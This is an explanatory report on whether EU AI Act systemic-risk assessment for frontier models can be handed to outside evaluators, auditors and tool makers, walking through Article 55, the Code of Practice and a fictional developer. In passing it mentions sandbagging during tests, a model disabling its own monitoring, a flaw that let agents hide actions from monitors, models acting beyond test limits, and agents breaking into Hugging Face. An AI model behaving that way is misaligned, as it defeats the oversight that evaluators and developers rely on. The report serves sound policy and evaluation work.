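# Whether systemic-risk assessment for frontier AI can be delegated to third-party tools and organisations

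## What a systemic-risk assessment is and what delegating it can mean

In a systemic-risk assessment, the developer of a highly capable AI model works out what large-scale harm the model could cause and decides whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of such a model (the company that places it on the EU market under its own name) to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. A developer can buy much of this work. Testing organisations run evaluations, auditors check safety practices, and software companies sell filters that block dangerous requests. How far a developer can rely on them depends partly on what an assessment consists of and partly on what "delegating" means, since the word covers at least four arrangements.

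Article 55 is short, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should meet these duties. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) sets out a full procedure. Providers may sign the Code to show that they comply. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, still has to judge whether they comply.

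### Systemic risk

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly than ordinary speech, where it means a risk that threatens a whole system. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page has three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, that is, through the products and services that other companies build on the model. The Act defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

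On its face, the condition about capabilities means that a harm a much weaker model could cause just as easily is not a systemic risk in this sense, however serious it is. Because capability is hard to measure, the law uses training compute as a proxy. Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, the experts who chaired the drafting said they had written for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. If the threshold stays where it is, companies with far smaller safety teams will probably have to meet the same assessment requirement, and they will have more reason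 to look for outside help.

Signatories must always consider four risks, which the Code lists by name:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for instance by automating the search for flaws in software.
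- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

They also have to look for others. The Code's examples range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power.

### An assessment, step by step

Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model, Alder-1, that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. (The company, the model and all the figures that follow are fictional.)

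Before Alder tests anything, it writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that sets out how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For cyber offence, Alder picks a test in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network without human help. If a model succeeds in more than 30% of attempts, Alder will release it only with extra safeguards. Above 80%, Alder will not release it. As CSET pointed out, providers choose their own tolerance for risk, but because they fix it in advance, they cannot quietly adjust it when a release date approaches.

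Alder then identifies the risks. It must include cyber offence, which is on the mandatory list. It also writes scenarios, which are short accounts of how the harm might happen. In one, a moderately skilled criminal group uses Alder-1 to break into hospital networks. In another, thieves copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and run it without safeguards.

The next step is analysis, which the Code divides into five overlapping parts. Alder gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident records and interviews with security experts. It runs model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. It models the risk by tracing how someone's access to the model could lead to harm. It estimates probability and severity, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Alder also monitors the model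 once it is on the market and uses the results in later rounds of analysis.

For the hospital scenario, Alder's testers build a mock network and have the model attack it. They must bring out the model's full ability, at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms during the test (sandbagging). So they remove the model's trained refusals and give it hacking tools. The model gets into the network in 22% of attempts.

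That figure does not yet give Alder the risk to a real hospital, because the test used a mock network. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about what would happen outside the test settings. Alder still has to ask how many groups would try this, what they could have done without Alder-1, and whether the hospital's defenders would notice. It judges the risk to be "unlikely, with severe consequences".

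The next step is the acceptance decision, in which the provider determines whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable and, on that basis, whether to proceed. Alder-1's 22% is below the 30% line, but signatories must add a safety margin for the weaknesses of their own assessment, for later improvements in the model and for safeguards that might fail. When Alder released its previous model, outsiders with better tools soon scored 12 percentage points higher than Alder had. Adding 12 to 22 gives 34%, so Alder treats the model as over the line and cannot release it as it stands.

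A mitigation is a measure that lowers a risk. Safety mitigations act on the model or on access to it, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, or restricting some functions to vetted users. Security mitigations protect the weights from theft. Alder installs a filter, limits advanced cyber work to vetted customers, and tightens control over who can copy the weights.

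Alder then repeats the whole assessment. This round has to cover how well the safeguards withstand attack, so the testers try to trick the filter. The success rate falls to 3%. The filter doesn't help in the theft scenario, because thieves would run the model without it, so there Alder's case rests entirely on its security. This time Alder judges the risks acceptable. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR much the same loop of testing, fixes and more testing before a decision on release.

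Alder sets all this out in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report has to include a detailed justification for going ahead and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Alder names one such condition, that somebody publishes a reliable way around the filter. Somebody does this four months after release, and Alder has to update the report based on a new assessment.

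The Code's glossary defines systemic-risk assessment as identifying the risk, analysing it and deciding whether it is acceptable. The hacking exercise is one technique within that process, and it is the easiest part to picture and probably the easiest to buy.

### Who takes part

Seven kinds of organisation can have a hand in a case like Alder's:

- The model developer trains the model and decides whether to release it.
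- An evaluator tests the model, often with skills that the developer lacks.
- An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria.
- A maker of safety tools supplies filters, monitoring software or ready-made tests.
- A cloud host runs the model on its computers and guards the machines that hold the weights.
- A downstream company builds products on the model, and may modify it by further training.
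- The regulator, in the EU the AI Office, judges whether the provider has met its duties.

An audit is an independent check that is broader than a test of one model. An evaluator might report that Alder-1 broke into a network in 22% of attempts, while an auditor might ask whether Alder followed its own Framework when it saw that number. The Code mentions third-party auditors as a possible source of outside assurance but does not define an audit, so each audit's scope depends on what the parties agree.

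Alder's legal position would not change if it commissioned the whole model from someone else. In the European Commission's text, the Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed and places it on the market under its own name.

### Four things "delegating" can mean

Say that Alder has no cyber specialists and wants to delegate that part of the assessment. It could mean any of the following.

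Alder could use another organisation's tool, for example by running a published set of hacking exercises instead of writing its own, or by licensing a filter. Alder's staff would choose the tool, operate it and interpret the results. The drafters of the Code did not object to this, and Samwald and colleagues recognised that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure is efficient.

Alder could have another organisation do the testing. The evaluator would get access to Alder-1, run the exercises, and report the 22% figure and how it was reached. Alder's staff would still have to work out what 22% means for hospitals. In most cases, signatories must use independent outside evaluators anyway, in addition to testing the model themselves.

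Alder could delegate the judgement as well as some of the work by adopting another organisation's conclusion. For example, the evaluator might write that the cyber risk of Alder-1 is acceptable, and Alder might copy that sentence into its Model Report without working through the reasoning.

Alder could instead try to pass on responsibility by signing a contract that releases it once the evaluator gives its approval. Under that contract, if Alder-1 later helped to shut down a hospital, the regulator and the victims would have to turn to the evaluator.

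These differ in kind, not just in degree, so permission to do one does not imply permission to do the next. Suppose the filter's maker tested it on 10,000 single chat messages and it blocked 99% of the dangerous ones. Alder may use the filter. But Alder sells Alder-1 as an agent that works alone for hours, and an attacker can split an intrusion into two hundred steps that each look harmless. The 99% figure is accurate, but it measures very little of Alder's risk. The filter's maker has done nothing wrong, because it did not know about the hospital scenario or the plan to sell an agent, and it had no part in setting the 30% threshold. Somebody had to consider those facts together, and only Alder had all of them. If permission to use the filter also moved responsibility to its maker, that job would fall to a company without the information to do it.

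There is also a gap between testing a model and reaching a conclusion about its risk. Suppose the evaluator tests Alder-1 in June, and in July Alder connects it to a web browser and gives it more computing power for each task. The June result remains correct for the June version. But under the Code, a "model" generally includes all the versions that together make up the risk, and versions with different tools count separately. An evaluator who didn't know about the July changes cannot have reached a conclusion about the July version.

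Even when a provider can adopt an evaluator's conclusion, the law stops it from passing on responsibility. The evaluator might have seen everything and been right about all of it, and Alder would still be answerable, because the EU AI Act places the duties on the provider. The Code leaves room for outside assurance about a signatory's process, but its model arrangement makes the signatory's own executives the owners of the risks. Lawmakers chose this approach, and could instead have licensed evaluators and made them liable for mistakes. Whether a filter suits a particular model is a question of fact, but evidence that the filter is excellent does not settle who should be answerable when it fails, because that depends on which rule works best.

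The inference also fails in the other direction, because a rule that keeps Alder responsible for everything does not stop it from buying every test it needs.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, including on independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In September leading developers promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This promise concerns testing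 and conclusions more than responsibility. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had started to receive such access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September.

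## What EU law lets a developer hand over

The EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for assessing a model's systemic risks but does not specify whose staff must do the work. Under the Code, signatories may share some parts of an assessment and must involve outsiders in others, but they still decide whether the risks are acceptable. A provider that has not signed can choose its methods more freely but is less sure that the Commission will accept them.

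### Article 55 and recital 114

Article 55(1) places its four duties (evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and security) on "providers". According to the text reproduced in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, whether they arise from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.

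These duties do not mention outside testers, and the article neither permits nor forbids a provider to hire them.

Recital 114 comes closer to an answer, stating that providers should perform the necessary evaluations, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which explain the articles' purpose and help courts interpret them. They cannot create a duty that the articles lack.

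The recital helps a developer that wants to hire testers, because it treats outside testing as one way for the provider to carry out its own duty. The word "or" also suggests that internal testing can sometimes be enough, though the recital does not say when. The phrase covers only testing. For the wider duty to assess and mitigate risk, the recital mentions risk-management policies, monitoring after release, and cooperation with other companies along the value chain. It does not address providers that adopt someone else's conclusion.

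### The Code task by task

The official text of the Code is on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The table below follows the Code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald and colleagues. Nearly every measure in it begins with "Signatories will", so the first column, which lists what signatories do themselves, is the default. The second column lists what the text leaves open to others, and the third lists where a signatory has to bring in outsiders or their findings.

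| Task | The signatory must do | The signatory may share | The signatory must involve outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework (Commitment 1) | Write it, apply it, and review it at least every 12 months once a model is on the market | Forecasts of when its models will reach higher risk tiers | No requirement |
| Identifying risks (Commitment 2) | Run the process and write the scenarios | Consultation with academics, civil society and others | No requirement, though it must consider relevant information from the AI Office |
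| Analysis other than model tests (Measures 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4) | Gather information, model the risk, and estimate its probability and severity | Expert panels, interviews and surveys | No requirement |
| Model evaluations before release (Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3) | Run internal evaluations and ensure that evaluations are rigorous | Evaluation methods and infrastructure | Independent external evaluators, with two exemptions |
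| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | Gather information, and monitor the model in its own products | Bug bounties, community tests and joint research | Free access for independent external evaluators, with one exemption |
| Acceptance decision (Commitment 4) | Set criteria, apply them with a safety margin, and decide whether to proceed | Outside input into the decision | No requirement |
| Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) | Put suitable measures in place | The building of tools, on which the text has no rule | No requirement |
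| Security (Commitment 6 and Appendix 4) | Set a security goal and meet it | Public testing through bug bounties | Outside reviews, if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Model Report (Commitment 7) | Justify going ahead, and report to the AI Office | Details of evaluators' access and resources, which evaluators may send themselves | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers |
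| Internal responsibilities (Commitment 8) | Assign four responsibilities across the organisation | Assurance, to which outside auditors may contribute | No requirement |
| Serious incidents (Commitment 9) | Track, investigate and report them | Information from users and downstream companies | No requirement |

Putting a task in the first column takes some interpretation. The words "Signatories will" alone do not prove that a signatory has to make the acceptance decision itself, because they also introduce the measure on model evaluations, which a signatory can clearly hire people to help with. What the decision involves and what the signatory has to report about it are better evidence.

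### The decision to proceed

The acceptance decision applies to developing and using a model as well as to placing it on the market. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that finds the risks unacceptable, or expects them to become so soon, may have to restrict or withdraw the model, as well as add mitigations and repeat the assessment. An evaluator cannot take most of these steps. The testers in the fictional Alder case could report a serious problem, but only Alder could take Alder-1 off the market.

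The determination also covers more than any one evaluator is likely to see. Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to judge each risk it has identified and then the overall systemic risk. Alder's cyber evaluator might be right about cyber offence without having looked at manipulation, loss of control, or how securely Alder stores the weights.

Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to describe in its Model Report how it reached the decision, whether input from outside parties informed the decision, and whether and how the findings of independent evaluators did. Alder may therefore give its evaluator's opinion a lot of weight, as long as it tells the AI Office. It still has to supply its own detailed justification, including its safety margins.

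Measure 7.4 also requires the signatory to provide any available reports from its outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and states that providing them does not imply endorsement. If an evaluator writes that Alder-1's cyber risk is acceptable, Alder does not adopt that statement as its own justification by attaching the report. The Code gives evaluators no veto, so Alder may disagree with a finding that the risk is unacceptable and release the model anyway, but the AI Office will normally have both the evaluator's report and Alder's own.

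None of these provisions expressly forbids a signatory from adopting an evaluator's reasoning. Alder could read the report, check it against what it knows about its own plans, and agree with it. But the Code seems to rule out Alder copying a conclusion that it cannot explain.

Commitment 8 points the same way. It requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation, to give those people suitable resources (staff, money, information and computing power), and to promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities and describes an arrangement for them. A signatory that follows the arrangement, as far as its risks make appropriate, benefits from a presumption that it has met the measure:

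- **Oversight** of the whole process goes to a committee of the board, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to executives who also run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Support and monitoring**, which includes conducting risk assessments, goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
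- **Assurance**, which means telling the board whether the process is adequate, goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, with help from outside "as appropriate".

Outsiders have a role only in assurance. The executive responsible for risk assessments could commission extensive testing, but the job of assessing stays with a named person inside the company. Smaller companies may use a simpler arrangement, such as having one board member take on the oversight. A signatory may also allocate responsibilities differently, but it then loses the presumption and has to show that its allocation is clear and suitable.

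### Outside evaluation before release

Under Appendix 3.5, the Code's main requirement to use outsiders, adequately qualified independent external evaluators must evaluate the model "in addition to internal model evaluations". Alder therefore could not close its testing team and buy all its evaluations from outside, however good the outside team was. The requirement also applies to each risk separately. An expert in network intrusion is not qualified to test for biological weapons, so many signatories will need more than one evaluator.

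Appendix 3 applies to the full assessment, which a signatory must complete at least before it places the model on the market. During training, the signatory can run lighter checks, such as automated tests at set intervals, without following the appendix and so without outside evaluators. Later changes to the model may require outside evaluators again. If Alder connects Alder-1 to a web browser and this materially undermines its earlier justification, it must redo the full assessment before releasing the change, though it may reuse any parts of the old one that still apply.

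#### Who counts as an outsider

Under the glossary's definition, an "independent external" person or organisation must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also be free from the signatory's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations, with contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

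The definition does not say whether an ordinary testing fee amounts to financial dependence. A contractor that earned most of its income from Alder would probably not meet the definition. Alder might still use that contractor's work in its internal evaluation, but it would need a different evaluator to satisfy Appendix 3.5. In June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on these independence and qualification requirements (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

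Besides being independent, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk in question and experience of testing models. They must also have proper information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. Appendix 3.4 gives examples of suitable qualifications for internal and external testing teams, including a relevant PhD, a published and widely used evaluation method, and three years' work in a directly relevant field.

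#### What the signatory must provide

The signatory must give its evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Depending on the risk, access can include the model's internal workings, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators may also need relevant training data and past test results. They need enough computing power to repeat their tests, and engineers who can tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a software bug.

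Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of an appropriate period for designing, running and analysing tests for most risks and methods. This isn't a fixed minimum, and a new method might well need longer.

Appendix 3.4 explicitly lets a signatory take an evaluator's word on only one matter. A signatory that engages independent external evaluators "may rely on the latter's assurances" about whether they have enough staff. This very narrow permission makes sense because the signatory supplies the model access and can see whether it is adequate, but cannot easily see how many qualified people the evaluator has assigned.

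Signatories appear to remain responsible for the quality of evaluations that outsiders carry out. Appendix 3.1 requires them to ensure that evaluations are accurate within the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible, and outside evaluations take place under the same appendix. However, Appendix 3.5 bars a signatory from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests unless the evaluator expressly agrees. The bar is reasonable, because a developer that could watch the tests might train its model to pass them. But it means Alder has to vouch for tests whose inputs and outputs it may not be allowed to analyse.

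The Model Report makes this harder because it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The practical answer is probably for Alder and the evaluator to agree in a contract, before testing starts, which transcripts Alder will see, when, and what it may use them for. Alder could then check, for example, whether the testers had given the model the right tools, without being able to influence the result.

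#### The two exemptions

A signatory does not need an outside evaluator if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that has already gone through the process. It is also exempt if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies.

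interface, a European think tank, had recommended something close to this while the Code was still in preparation. It wanted third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. It argued that this would allow for a young evaluation industry while giving new organisations enough certainty to enter the market. The final text is looser, because it also exempts similarly safe models and offers the 20-day call only as an example of a proper search.

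A signatory that searches for an outside evaluator and finds none must take account of the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose Alder's next model, Alder-2, breaks into the mock network in 16% of attempts, and Alder's line is still 30%. With the usual safety margin of 12 percentage points, the total is 28% and the model passes. But if Alder can't find an outside evaluator, nobody has checked whether its testers missed something, so Alder widens the margin to 15 points. The total is then 31%, and Alder cannot release the model without further safeguards.

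The Code does not specify how much wider the margin should be, and a signatory that wanted to release its model would have a reason to keep the increase small. Under Measure 7.4, a signatory without an outside evaluator must still explain in the Model Report how it met the conditions for an exemption, and one that used an evaluator must explain its choice in terms of the qualification criteria.

### Access after release and security reviews

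Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, requires further external access to the model once it is on the market. The signatory must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written-out reasoning if available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must also publish its criteria for selecting applicants. Similarly safe models are exempt, but failing to find evaluators does not exempt a signatory.

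The measure also protects the testers. The signatory may not retaliate against them legally or technically, whatever they find or publish, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. It may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases. It also may not train its models on the inputs or outputs of their tests without permission.

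Before release, the signatory has to make sure that an evaluation takes place. After release, it has to give evaluators access, and they largely decide what to look for. They can therefore test a scenario that neither Alder nor its first evaluator had considered. But nobody has to test any particular risk, so Alder could not count on these evaluators to fill a known gap in its own monitoring.

Under Appendix 4.5 of the Code, signatories need independent external validation of their security measures "if internal expertise is inadequate". They obtain it through regular outside reviews or another method that achieves the same aim. A company with a strong security team may therefore not need such a review. However, a strong internal evaluation team does not remove the need for an outside evaluator under Appendix 3.5.

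Under this condition, the signatory initially decides whether its own expertise is adequate, and a company with a weak security team may not realise how weak it is. Other parts of the appendix reduce this problem somewhat by calling for frequent simulated attacks and, for systems open to the public, rewards for people who report flaws. If an independent party carries out a security review, the signatory must give the available report to the AI Office on the same terms as an evaluator's report.

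### Whether outside evaluation is a legal duty for everyone

In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told reporters in Lisbon that companies with very capable models must have external experts test them. She called this an obligation under the AI Act while describing the AI Office's requests for information, according to the Portuguese newspaper ECO's report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. If she is right and the obligation covers every provider of such models, a provider that tests only in-house is breaking the law even if it never signed the Code.

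The text of the Act does not support a claim that broad. None of the four duties in Article 55(1) mentions outsiders, and recital 114 allows for internal "or" external testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. In the copy published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving Article 55 unchanged.

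The requirement comes from the Code, which is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. According to the European Commission, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must use alternative means to show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. A company that rejected the Safety and Security chapter would have to do the same for its systemic-risk duties.

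Virkkunen's description is close to correct for signatories of the Code. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Signatories have committed to Appendix 3.5 for any model with systemic risk, subject to its two exemptions. A signatory that ignored the appendix could no longer cite the Code as evidence of compliance on that subject, and would have to persuade the Commission some other way.

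The duty arguably also extends to companies like Meta. Article 55(1) requires evaluation with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". If the leading developers all use outside evaluators, the Commission could say that in-house testing no longer meets that standard, and that "appropriate" testing in recital 114 means outside testing for a very capable model. CSET suggested in 2025 that the Safety and Security chapter might shape global expectations by serving as a minimum standard of practice.

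This argument has some force, but the wording of the article counts against it. "State of the art" describes the protocols and tools a provider tests with, and does not obviously determine who does the testing. A non-signatory could use the best available methods, put its testers outside the control of its product managers, and give the Commission full transcripts. It is uncertain whether that would be adequate, since Article 55 does not list the acceptable alternatives and the EU courts would make the final decision, but the Act leaves the company room to try. The Commission's own *Call for participants* is more cautious than Virkkunen was, presenting external evaluations as part of how providers "can demonstrate compliance" under the Code.

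In practice, a non-signatory may find it easier to hire an evaluator than to argue that it doesn't need one. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance would give them. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* warned that those other ways could take more time and effort.

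Article 92 also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate any provider's model on its behalf, as the Commission explains in its implementing regulation. This enforcement power does not oblige providers to commission their own tests before release, and the *Call for participants* expressly distinguishes these experts from the evaluators that providers engage.

Lawmakers could make outside evaluation compulsory for everyone by amending Article 55. The Commission might also be able to do so under Article 56(9). According to the copy published by DATUREX GmbH, a German data-protection firm, the Commission may adopt common rules for carrying out the Article 55 duties if an official assessment finds a code inadequate. That route looks closed for now, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate.

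## The case for developers doing the assessment themselves

The argument for developers doing the assessment is that they know their models best, can test them at any time and can act on what they find. On this view, outsiders help with particular tasks and check parts of the result. The Frontier Model Forum took this position in an August 2025 report, writing that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them. The Forum calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit", and the companies on its website include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report mostly describes what its member companies do or have considered doing, so it is better evidence of how developers see the question than of whether they are right.

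### Knowledge of the system

A test result depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes this software, the "harness", which gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it recover from mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyber-attacks when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session, so that the model kept the details it needed. An evaluator who left this feature out would have underestimated what the model could do for an attacker. The people who trained the model are the most likely to know which features matter.

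Developers also have the equipment to do the assessment. Before releasing gpt-oss, its models with freely downloadable weights, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them to be dangerous in biology or hacking. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major AI labs have the infrastructure and skills for that experiment. So OpenAI's staff did the retraining, and outside experts reviewed the methods and results over several weeks.

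A developer can pass some of this knowledge on, and OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on drawing out its models' full ability. Developers can also miss faults in systems they know well. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI's staff had missed these flaws despite having the knowledge to find them. But the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and would probably have found much less without it.

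### Continuous testing and quick action

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, trains its next model for twelve weeks and saves a copy every week. If outsiders start testing the week-four copy as soon as it is ready and take 20 business days, they finish in week eight, when Alder already has four newer copies. Alder's own staff could run a shorter test on every copy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company may assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development and after release. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders who review a developer's safety argument see it at one point in time and may miss later changes.

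Insiders can also respond faster. If an Alder engineer discovers that the model has learned to disable its own monitoring, her manager can stop the training run the same day. An outside evaluator would first have to convince someone at Alder that the finding was real.

Both advantages come from being close to the work, which doesn't require being an employee. Mowshowitz reported that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Such a team could test successive versions and raise an alarm the same day, but it could not stop the training run.

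### Access to weights and dangerous findings

Testers often need a version of the model without its safeguards, and their reports may explain how to misuse it. Each additional organisation that holds the model or the reports could leak them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the information they need, and only after they have shown that they can protect it. CNA reported that developers also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals.

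Besides theft, outside testing carries the risk that a model will act beyond the intended limits of a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August 2026 that this had happened at two outside testing partners. But keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

A developer can also reduce the exposure by having evaluators work on its premises instead of sending them the model. In the METR and Redwood pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. Security is a good reason to limit how many outsiders have access and where they work, but it is not sufficient reason to exclude them all.

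### Keeping the ability to judge

A company that relies on others to assess its models may lose the expertise it needs to judge the results. Suppose Alder closes its cyber team and pays others to do all its testing. Three years later, one evaluator reports that a new model breaks into the mock network in 22% of attempts, and another reports 35%. The difference could come from better tools, looser scoring or a fault in one of the tests. If nobody at Alder can tell which, Alder cannot make a sensible acceptance decision, however good both evaluators are. It would also struggle to choose an evaluator, or to notice that one had misunderstood its product.

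In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI had the in-house expertise to judge each of the reviewers' recommendations separately. It adopted some, rejected others and published its reasons. A company without its own specialists could only have accepted or ignored the whole list. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic sets the more ambitious goal of making its internal testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

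This argument seems right, though it rests more on reasoning about organisations than on measurements. It only supports developers keeping enough expertise to question a specialist, which is less than they would need to replace one. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that one benefit of outside help is that developers need not maintain large teams in every area of risk.

### What outside help adds

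The Forum divides outside help by purpose: confirming the developer's work, testing the model by other methods, or supplying skills the developer lacks.

To check Alder's 22% result, an assessor could rerun the hacking exercise with the same prompts and scoring. This can expose mistakes in the original test, but it takes time and computing power, and a model's answers vary from run to run. The assessor could instead review the test's design and ask whether the mock network measures real attacking ability or only skill at puzzles. The assessor could also examine the whole argument from test results to release decision, which may reveal, for instance, that Alder treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. A reviewer who works only from documents sees how Alder meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

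The Forum uses "robustness" for assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods, such as designing new tasks or attacking the safeguards as a criminal would. These assessments give outsiders their best chance of finding a risk that Alder never considered. The quality of their methods varies, though, and the Forum notes that people with both skill in testing models and deep knowledge of a field such as biology are still scarce. Even expert attackers may miss a technique that somebody discovers after release.

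The Forum calls the last purpose "supplementation". A biosecurity specialist might help Alder write a test that Alder's staff then run and interpret. This can greatly improve the assessment, but it provides little independent scrutiny because the specialist helps produce the result.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model close to one might also benefit from robustness testing. This is reasonable if the developer has correctly judged how far the model is from the threshold. If the developer's own tests have underestimated the model's capabilities, it will choose targeted confirmation alone for a model that also needs robustness testing.

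### How much outside findings count in release decisions

Leading developers treat outside findings as evidence and keep the decision for themselves. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it "may solicit" input from outside experts. This wording is looser than the Code's, which requires independent external evaluators. OpenAI lists third-party evaluations among the additional evidence it uses to validate its own results, and it reaches a "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed a threshold. It says its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the evidence and then recommends to senior leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

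At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The company usually seeks feedback from trusted outsiders, but it promises a full external review of its periodic Risk Reports only in two situations. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, requests one. The second is when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The threshold for such a model concerns the automation of AI research, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls it a very high bar.

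The timing also limits the reviewers' influence. They receive the report at about the same time as the board and the trust, normally after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. They then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic calls external review an experiment and hopes to have reviewers finish before the board and the trust consider a report.

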